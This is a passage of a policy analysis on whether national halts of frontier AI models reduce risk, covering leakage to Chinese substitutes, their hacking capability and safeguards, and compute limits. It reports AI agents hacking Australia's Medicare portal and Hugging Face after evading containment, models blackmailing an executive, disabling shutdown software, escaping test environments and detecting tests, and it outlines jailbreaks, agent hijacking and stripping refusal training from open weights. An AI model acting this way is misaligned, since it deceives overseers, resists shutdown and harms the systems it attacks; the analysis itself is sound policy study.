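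The timing also suggests that GLM's traffic rose because of the release of GLM-5.2, not because Fable users switched to it. Fable became unavailable on the night of Friday 12 June. Over the next three days, GLM's traffic was below its usual level, at 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. A rush of Fable users should have shown up sooner, since GLM-5.1 was available all weekend.

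Sources disagree about when GLM-5.2 came out, mainly because Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released it in stages. Zhipu gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights under the permissive MIT licence on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026), posted on 13 June, confirms the first date and says the weights would follow the next week. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.2* (2026) lists the model under 15 June and dates access for other companies' software to 16 June. *Quantitative Analysis* is therefore wrong to place the 16 June release one day after the ban. Because of the staged release, OpenRouter's figures also leave out developers who bought Zhipu's own subscription that first weekend.

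Users had reasons to choose GLM-5.2 apart from the shutdown. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes it as the top open model, although it was still behind Fable at producing business documents. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter was also already growing. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers' share of the traffic it tracked rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to April 2026, two months before the order. The whole market grew elevenfold over the same year. Gordon reports that the four most used models on the platform in the week of Fable's launch were all Chinese.

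Chinese models have stayed near the top since Fable came back. In a later ranking on OpenRouter's own site, seven of the ten most used models are Chinese, a newer GLM is fourth, and no Claude model makes the list. Such rankings favour cheap models because they count tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens when Fable cost $50, so a developer could spend far more on Claude and still send most tokens to DeepSeek. Free promotions by coding tools also inflate the counts, as Dataconomy notes of an earlier MiniMax model.

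None of this gives a leakage rate, because the weekly figures combine all Claude models and don't track individual users. Many of Fable's users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days before and which the order didn't cover. That counts as leakage, but the government had no reason to object. It had said models below Mythos's level were not a threat, and since July Fable has passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

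Fable had also been public for only three days, so hardly any company could have come to depend on it. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's view that this limited Anthropic's direct losses. If every frontier model in the United States were halted, customers could not fall back on an older Claude or GPT-5.5, and far more of them would have to choose between a foreign model and none. The modest movement towards GLM in June is therefore a poor guide to how many customers would move to foreign models in a general halt.

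### Trust in American supply

Foreign governments and companies learned from the order that Washington could cut them off from an American model overnight. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it "another wake-up call". *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the episode to the Snowden leaks of 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. The leaks exposed surveillance by American intelligence and set off a search for European alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration reformed its surveillance rules, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

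Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point to several announcements in the days after the order. Besides Zhipu's release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. The sales pitches surely responded to the order, but the models must already have been in preparation. Many governments had also begun looking for alternatives before the order. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning AI that a country controls itself, and few of those projects can have started in June.

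Customers who distrusted one American company didn't always turn to a Chinese one. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences instead. Customers also came back to Anthropic. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press report published after Opus 5 launched in late July, attributes a June dip in the company's revenue growth largely to the restrictions on Fable. It says growth has since recovered.

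The longer-lasting effect may be on how customers prepare. After the order, some advisers urged companies to keep models from several providers ready to run, so that losing one would not stop their work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Fortune that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until the US government made its criteria clearer. The government's later restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave them another reason. A company that has already connected and tested a foreign substitute can switch to it within minutes, so use may move to foreign providers faster in the next suspension than it did in this one, even if the suspended model is much more dangerous.

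## Which dangers does a halt remove at home even if AI keeps running abroad?

A country that halts AI at home protects itself from harm that happens only where AI is used, even if the rest of the world keeps using it. If a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan and the system goes wrong, that bank's customers suffer, but customers of a bank abroad that uses no AI do not. A halt gives hardly any protection from harm that AI can cause from abroad. An AI agent in a Californian data centre can break into a computer in Canberra whether or not anyone in Canberra uses AI.

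Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with dangers that cross borders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and the lock-in of something like a stable global dictatorship. All of these can reach a country that uses no AI, which helps explain why the paper calls for an international halt. The case for a national halt is stronger where the danger builds up inside a country's own institutions.

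### Institutions that come to need AI

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning is much better at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than at achieving what they want, such as safety. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up with a system that hides the force's failures and discourages people from complaining. People can notice this and choose a better measure for a while, but Christiano expects the systems eventually to become too complex for anyone to correct.

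His other scenario ends more suddenly. Some AI systems might seek influence for themselves. They would score well in training, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence, and they would keep behaving well while people could still replace them. They would have less reason to behave well once society relied on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or serious cyberattack might then knock out a few systems, pushing others into situations unlike anything in their training, and those would fail too.

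A halt removes dangers that arise when domestic institutions hand their work to AI. If a police force's AI system has been hiding complaints, suspending AI there removes that system. A chain of AI failures also can't pass through a power grid that people are running. Even a partial suspension helps. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each.

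*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate and listen to them, and it relies on police and soldiers who can refuse an order. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the state would resemble one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens.

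Skills can disappear before AI takes over the work. When companies and students expect AI to do a job soon, companies stop training people for it and students stop learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." A single month's suspension won't reverse it, but a suspension that employers expect to last, or to recur every year, gives them a reason to keep training people.

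*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces gradual loss of control to the deep integration of AI into society, and concludes that much of the work of managing this risk must be done where AI is deployed rather than where it is built. User countries can do that work because they control how their own hospitals and ministries operate, even though they have no say over how American or Chinese companies train models.

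A suspension does less to limit political influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry swayed laws and public attitudes for decades, and that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation. Suspending a company's product reduces what the company earns in the country, and so what it stands to gain by lobbying there. But if its customers move to a foreign supplier, that supplier then has the same reason to lobby. AI-generated articles and videos from abroad also continue to reach residents online.

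These are forecasts, and nobody has observed a society going through the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slows, people will keep more of their jobs and skills even without a suspension, so a suspension will prevent less harm.

### What a country pays for stopping alone

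Christiano expects that some states may actually slow AI down on their own and then quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only some countries give up AI's economic benefits, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. They still think limits on AI are worthwhile as "stopgaps" that could lead to more robust solutions.

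The argument is convincing for a permanent ban across the whole economy, but much less so for a short or narrow suspension. A country whose factories and armed forces did without AI for twenty years might become so poor and weak that its citizens' control over their government mattered little. A month without AI in one public service wouldn't put a country noticeably behind.

The penalty also depends on how much competition there is. An exporter that stops using AI can lose customers to foreign rivals, but a tax office that goes back to checking returns by hand doesn't lose taxpayers to a foreign tax office. The checks just take longer and cost the public more. Courts, benefits offices and licensing authorities are in a similar position, and citizens have the most to lose there if nobody can explain or correct a decision. Armed forces compete directly with foreign rivals, so a government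 would find it much harder to suspend their use of AI unilaterally.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. So the uses that save the most money are the most likely to continue through a foreign supplier, and those may be the uses an institution depends on most.

### A new supplier, the same dependence

A suspension reduces a domestic danger only as much as it reduces domestic use. Suppose 100 hospitals use an AI model to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, and the government suspends it. If 70 hospitals go back to having nurses decide and 30 buy a similar model from a foreign company, the number of hospitals that depend on AI falls by 70%. The other 30 are as dependent as before, and their nurses get no practice at making the decisions.

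AI use that organisations build into their procedures should move to foreign providers less than individual use of chatbots. A student can open an account with a foreign chatbot in a minute. A hospital usually has to invite bids, check that the software protects patients' records and connect it to its systems, and it may need a regulator's approval. Auditors can see what it bought, and a hospital that ignores an order risks losing its licence or funding.

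US Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, is an example of embedded use. Since January 2026, it has used private AI companies in six states to review requests for certain treatments before patients receive them. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes the reviews, reports long delays and wrongful refusals. Cohere Health, one of the companies, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Either way, the government knows which companies do the reviews and could stop them by ending their contracts, and doctors could not keep the reviews going by using a VPN. Traditional Medicare covered this care without AI review until the end of 2025, so it could return to that procedure.

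An order to hospitals or insurers wouldn't reach people who use AI on their own. More than 40 million Americans ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI figures in *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* (Becker's Hospital Review), and seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Doctors and nurses use AI too, and the share of American physicians who used it for at least one purpose rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. If an order stopped them from using AI on their employer's systems, some could type the same questions into a chatbot on their own phones.

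No study seems to have compared leakage from embedded and individual use. The only hint comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of Italy's ChatGPT block, which found an effect only among developers who listed an employer. This may be because companies obeyed the block more strictly than individuals did, or because developers who listed no employer relied less on ChatGPT before the block.

Procurement rules offer little protection if a hospital buys a finished product and the product's maker can change the model inside it. A software company that keeps several providers' models ready, as advisers urged after the June shutdown, could switch its hospital customers to a foreign model overnight, without a new contract and perhaps without their noticing. An order that aims to reduce dependence therefore has to name the task, such as by banning the use of any AI system to rank emergency patients,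 because if it names only a model, the company can substitute another.

### Attacks that come from abroad

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the government gave to parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public page, without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file.

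The damage was slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the portal was an old, separate system that held statistics. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also got into a New South Wales government site the same month, June, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

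A ban on using AI in Australia would not have prevented the breach, because nobody in Australia was using the agent. OpenAI was running it internally to evaluate its abilities, without the usual safeguards of a public model, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* explains. The American halt in force at the time didn't prevent the breach either, because it covered only two Anthropic models.

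Three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

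The United States could have prevented both incidents only with an order that covered what developers do with their own models. A halt on supply, like the one in June, leaves a company free to run tests. A halt on training would have helped only if it had begun before OpenAI finished the models involved. A halt on use would have worked if it had applied to OpenAI's own staff.

Such an order would also have had to be in force before the attacks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it didn't identify the Medicare breach until August. An emergency power that officials can use only after an incident, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have come too late to stop either, though it might have prevented further attacks by the same models.

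Even after a complete American halt, foreign developers would keep running their own tests, and an agent that escaped from one could reach the same portals. Engineered pathogens pose a similar problem, because a group abroad that uses AI to help make one can start an epidemic that spreads to every country, including those with no AI. A user country that stops alone can at most hinder would-be attackers on its own territory.

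A user country may also weaken its own defences if its suspension covers security work. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in October Australia took down several government websites for urgent repairs after foreign researchers had used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. If Australia banned that use, its defenders would lose tools that attackers abroad would still have.

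Reducing dependence on AI makes attacks from abroad less harmful, though not less likely. A cyberattack that disables a hospital's AI does less harm if the nurses can still work without it. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when institutions are already under strain. These crises can start in another country, but whether services keep running depends on the people and equipment at home.

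Australia has chosen not to ban AI. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a safety regulator and for legal duties on every frontier AI company "that wish[es] to operate in Australia", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and keep security controls in place at every stage of development. If these rules work, they could affect how companies test models in California, which a ban on Australian use can't do. A ban would remove that influence, because a company that can't sell in Australia has little reason to obey Australian rules. The plan is still a proposal, and Australia may be too small a market to make a large developer change how it tests its models.

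### A month without AI in electricity dispatch

Suppose a country's grid operator uses an AI system for dispatch, which means deciding minute by minute which power stations run so that supply matches demand. The AI forecasts demand and wind so well that the operator can keep fewer stations in reserve. Most of the staff who used to handle dispatch have retired or moved to other work. The government now orders the operator to run dispatch without AI for a month, using older software and human controllers. The grid and the figures that follow are invented.

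Switching the AI off for a month costs the grid operator an extra $10 million in fuel, because it has to keep more power stations in reserve, but the staff learn to work without the AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the AI becomes unavailable, whether through a fault, an attack or a foreign government's order, and that a blackout costs $1 billion a day. Unpractised staff would need three days to restore power, so the expected loss is $150 million a year. Practised staff would need six hours, which cuts the expected loss to $12.5 million. The practice therefore saves an expected $137.5 million over the following year. The AI also can't fail during the month it is off, which saves another $12.5 million.

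The benefits add up to $150 million, more than nine-tenths of it from the practice. But staff mistakes during the suspension could cause a blackout. If the chance of a one-day blackout during the month is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the suspension still leaves the country $120 million better off. At 20%, the expected loss is $200 million, and the country ends up $60 million worse off. The suspension breaks even when the chance is 14%.

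A government can lower that chance by preparing. It could suspend the AI in one region at a time, bring back retired controllers to train new ones, or choose a month with mild weather. It could also keep the AI on standby, ready to take over if the staff get into difficulty. Keeping it on standby makes sense if the purpose is to practise, but not if the government fears that the AI is out of control. Waiting makes a suspension riskier, because more of the experienced staff leave every year. If the test goes well, the government also learns that it can switch the AI off in an emergency.

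Suppose a user country suspends its grid operator's use of an American company's AI for a month. The benefits don't depend on what other countries do, because they come only from what happens in the operator's own control room. Leakage should be easy to prevent, because the government has only one licensed operator to inspect. But if the order names only the American model and the operator switches to a Chinese one, the staff learn nothing about working without AI, and the risk of an AI failure remains. Even if the operator stops using AI altogether, an agent abroad can still attack the grid, and if a connected neighbour's AI fails, the disturbance can cross the border. The staff would at least be better able to restore power afterwards.

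A host country, whose own company makes the AI, gets the same benefits by giving its grid operator the same order, without having to stop the company from supplying anyone else. Unlike a user country, it can also forbid the company to run tests in which an agent might escape and attack a grid.

If the host also stops supplying the model abroad, every foreign grid operator that relies on it could lose it within hours, as Fable's users did in June, whether or not its staff are ready. If three countries with unpractised staff each faced a 20% chance of a one-day blackout, their expected losses would be $600 million, four times what the host gains from its own month of practice. Several grids losing their AI on the same evening would also be close to the simultaneous failure Christiano describes, though a government order would be the cause. A few weeks' notice would give foreign operators time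 to rehearse, but a host that believes the model is already out of control may not be able to wait that long.

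## Are the foreign substitutes as dangerous as the systems switched off?

A grid operator that loses its American AI system overnight may have a Chinese one running within weeks. The effect on the grid's safety depends on what the new model can do, which requests its safeguards block and which faults it shares with the old one. These factors determine the relative hazard (h in the break-even rule), which differs between dangers. For example, a weaker model is less useful to a hacker but makes more mistakes when forecasting electricity demand.

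### How far behind the substitutes are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the index to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they measured how long it had been since the world's leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

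The rule for catching up is lenient, because an open model only had to beat the older leader in 5% of resamples of the test scores. If it had needed a higher estimated score than the older leader, the lag would have been six months. The average gap of 8 points also looks like more than four months' progress, since it is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

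Edwards and Emberson say the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. American companies also don't release all their strongest models. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost half. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models lag by about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built furniture.

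Open models and Chinese models are nearly the same category for this purpose, though the terms mean different things. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores 152 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149. A customer looking for a Chinese substitute in the spring would have lost no capability by choosing an open one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which favours slowing AI down, puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

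An overall index is a poor measure of any particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured hacking ability directly in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

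The lag in hacking was four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than its results show. The simulated network also had nobody defending it. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. The results don't show how soon an open model will repeat those jumps.

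Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was less capable at hacking than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack test on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The strongest models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let a hacker run any program on the victim's machine, and Kimi K3 managed none. Days earlier, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had written that K3 cut China's lag from months to weeks, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). That isn't true of hacking, though it may be true of writing web pages, where K3 topped a ranking.

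A less capable substitute can therefore be much safer with respect to the danger that prompted the suspension. If a government suspends a model because it can take over other people's computers, and hackers move to a model that failed to do so in all 41 attempts, h for that danger is well below 1 even if all of them move.

Repeated attempts narrow the difference, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. If one in ten is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, a hacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a run at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so one Claude run costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. However, more runs don't help if a model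 always gets stuck at the same step, and a real company might notice repeated break-in attempts.

A less capable substitute is more dangerous when the risk comes from ordinary mistakes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's testing centre, includes a task in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2's rewritten programs passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8's and 78% for GPT-5.5's. If those proportions carried over to everyday work, a programmer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would produce more than twice as many faults.

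### What their safeguards block

In September 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

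People still quote these figures, but newer Chinese models are better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and none worked. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models, though not as long as the American models. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and even the most effective public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

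GLM-5.2's safeguards did much less when a request didn't mention a crime. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building an attack on a piece of software step by step, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, although less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting hacking tasks either. The security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, did not check whether the information would have worked.

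CAISI has a stake in these comparisons. It belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June, and its 2025 report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, which has since changed its name, has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The Kimi K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, seems to be the centre's latest public assessment of a Chinese model.

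Even so, CAISI published GLM-5.2's results on hijacking, which an evaluator bent on making Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do. CAISI and AISI, which answers to a different government, both rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. No outside evaluator has confirmed the biology results. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also planned assessments for June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

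All these tests leave the model's safeguards in place, but a user with open weights can remove them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen each request with a classifier, ban customers who misuse it and withdraw the model altogether. A downloaded model comes with none of these controls. It still has its refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can undo it by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another technique, "abliteration", finds the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and edits it out.

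Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is fair for an attacker with the necessary skill and hardware, but less so for someone using Zhipu's website, because Zhipu can still screen what that person types. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and says Zhipu's service might give different results.

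Missing safeguards can outweigh lower capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers could do 100 units of harm a year with an American model if it had no filters, but its filters block 95% of that, leaving 5 units. A substitute with no filters is only a fifth as capable, so the same hackers could do 20 units of harm with it. Then h is 4, and the halt backfires once more than a quarter of the hackers' use has moved. If the American filters block only half of the harm, 50 units remain, h is 0.4, and the halt reduces harm even if every hacker moves. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the suspended model's own filters work. Published comparisons of hacking ability aren't enough to calculate h, because the testers switched off the American models' outer filters, which are on when the public uses the models.

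A halt may also send fewer new attackers to open-weight models than this suggests. Anyone who wanted an unfiltered model could already download one, so the hackers still using the American model are mostly those who get something from it that open models lack. Some of the people who want fewer filters are also defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, it used open-weight models for part of the work because Claude's filters wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack.

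### Faults that the substitutes share

Customers who move to another model usually leave a model-specific defect behind, but they may take a class-wide one with them.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known early evidence that some misbehaviour is common across AI models. It tested 16 models from several developers in fictional office scenarios. In one, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Rival companies in two countries had therefore produced models with the same behaviour. Companies have since replaced all the models tested, so the percentages are out of date.

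Similar faults appear in this year's Chinese models. When Fangcun warned DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun says the model's drive to finish its task can override caution. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of an environment built to contain it during a test, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done.

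Chinese models have also begun to detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that this awareness rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4-Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. Such awareness weakens the evidence on both sides, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in actual use. Fangcun gives the same warning about its own results.

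Part of the resemblance may come from copying. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, which would let it train a model to imitate Claude's answers. If this kind of training passes on faults as well as skills, the substitute trained most on the suspended model's answers is also the most likely to share its faults.

But two models can have the same fault and show it at very different rates. In 122 test runs that AISI reported on in August 2026, Mythos 5 took 17 actions without permission and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. If the runs were split between these two models, Mythos 5 would have had to account for about 109 of them for the rates to be equal. The counts are small and come from one set of tests. Still, both models are American and from the same generation, so even a switch between domestic models may change a customer's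 risk several-fold.

Even for a class-wide defect, h could be 0.2 or 5 rather than exactly 1, depending on which substitute people choose. A government that fears such a defect can run the same test on the likely substitutes before it orders a halt. It doesn't need the foreign developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because its testers can download it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### Can foreign providers take the customers?

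If the United States halted supply, Chinese providers would struggle to serve everyone who lost access. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a larger share, about 11%, but it counts the electricity the chips draw rather than the work they do, and China's chips probably do less work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Huawei has overtaken the American company Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

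Suppose the United States and China each use half of their computing power to serve customers and half for research. American companies' customers would then use eight units of computing power for every unit China has in total. If Chinese companies stopped all their research and used the freed half-unit for those customers, they could serve about 6% of them. Chinese models are often smaller and cheaper to run, and if they needed only a quarter as much computing power for the same work, Chinese companies could serve 25%. The even split is a guess, but under any plausible split, most of the displaced customers would have no Chinese provider for some time.

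Moonshot ran short of computing capacity even without an American halt. On 19 July, three days after releasing Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of what its chips could handle. Liu and Zhang's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (2026) says the company kept serving existing subscribers and the pause covered only consumers. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models, The Korea Times reports. In the Associated Press's *China’s new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says the main reason was probably that Moonshot hadn't expected K3 to be so popular. A surge in demand caused by an American halt would surprise it even more.

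Smaller models are easier to supply. Fangcun says DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October. That is slightly more than the entire platform handled in the last week of the June shutdown. So a displaced customer might easily find a cheap Chinese model but struggle to find one like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Such rationing lowers h for hacking as well as the leakage rate L, because the models with spare capacity are the less capable ones.

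Open-weight Chinese models can get around the shortage because they don't have to run on Chinese chips. Chinese companies already rent American chips. 80,000 Hours lists a deal between Tencent and Oracle and a ByteDance cluster in Norway, and says most of the rented computing power is in South-East Asia. American companies can also run Chinese models themselves. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot.

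If Washington halted the American models, these companies could send more of their work to software they already run. The halt would also free up chips for that software, because the data centres that had been serving Claude and GPT would be idle and their owners would want other customers.

### From test results to L and h

The leakage from a halt in a host country therefore depends heavily on how the government words the order. If the United States halted only American developers' models, Amazon and Microsoft could use their idle machines to run GLM and Kimi, and L could approach 1 for any work those models do well. If the order covered every model above a certain capability, whoever made it, the same companies could not host any such model. Most of the leakage would then have to move to foreign servers and privately owned hardware, and L might stay low for months. The two House committees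 recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. This would close the domestic hosting route for the institutions where dependence matters most, but not for software companies.

The chip shortage does not reduce leakage from a user country. If a country with 1% of the world's demand suspends American models, Chinese providers need spare capacity for only that 1%. The country's leakage rate depends on its own rules and inspections.

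Shortages hardly affect attackers in either case. A criminal group that needs a few hundred runs of V4-Pro at $1.19 each can always find the computing power, so L may be close to 1 for attackers while it is a tenth for everyone else. The halt's value against attackers therefore depends almost entirely on h. Going by the July tests, h is well below 1 for the most advanced hacking, if the suspended model's filters are easy to get past. For help with biological weapons, h is more likely to be above 1, because the American models refuse more and nobody can take back an open model's weights. The biological weapons estimate is less certain because CAISI measured how readily the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

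The value of h also changes after the order. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months in hacking, one of them will match a newly released American model within that time, and people will be able to remove the open model's safeguards. h could then rise from 0.2 at the start of a halt to above 1 within a year, unless the substitutes' progress depended on copying the suspended model.

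## Does a halt buy time for a fix, or give away a lead?

If foreign models catch up within months, a halt has to achieve something in those months. Its defenders say it gives people time to fix the problems with AI systems. Its opponents say the country gives away its lead and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway. Much of the disagreement is about how long the fix takes.

Suppose a government stops its developers just as they reach a dangerous capability, such as the ability to take over computers across the internet, and foreign developers are G months behind. The halt buys enough time if

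F + A < G,

where F is the number of months people need to find a fix and A the number they need to put it in place. If engineers find a fix in three months but need another six to install it, they finish too late to stop a foreign system that arrives in month five.

The fix also has to reach the place where the danger arises:

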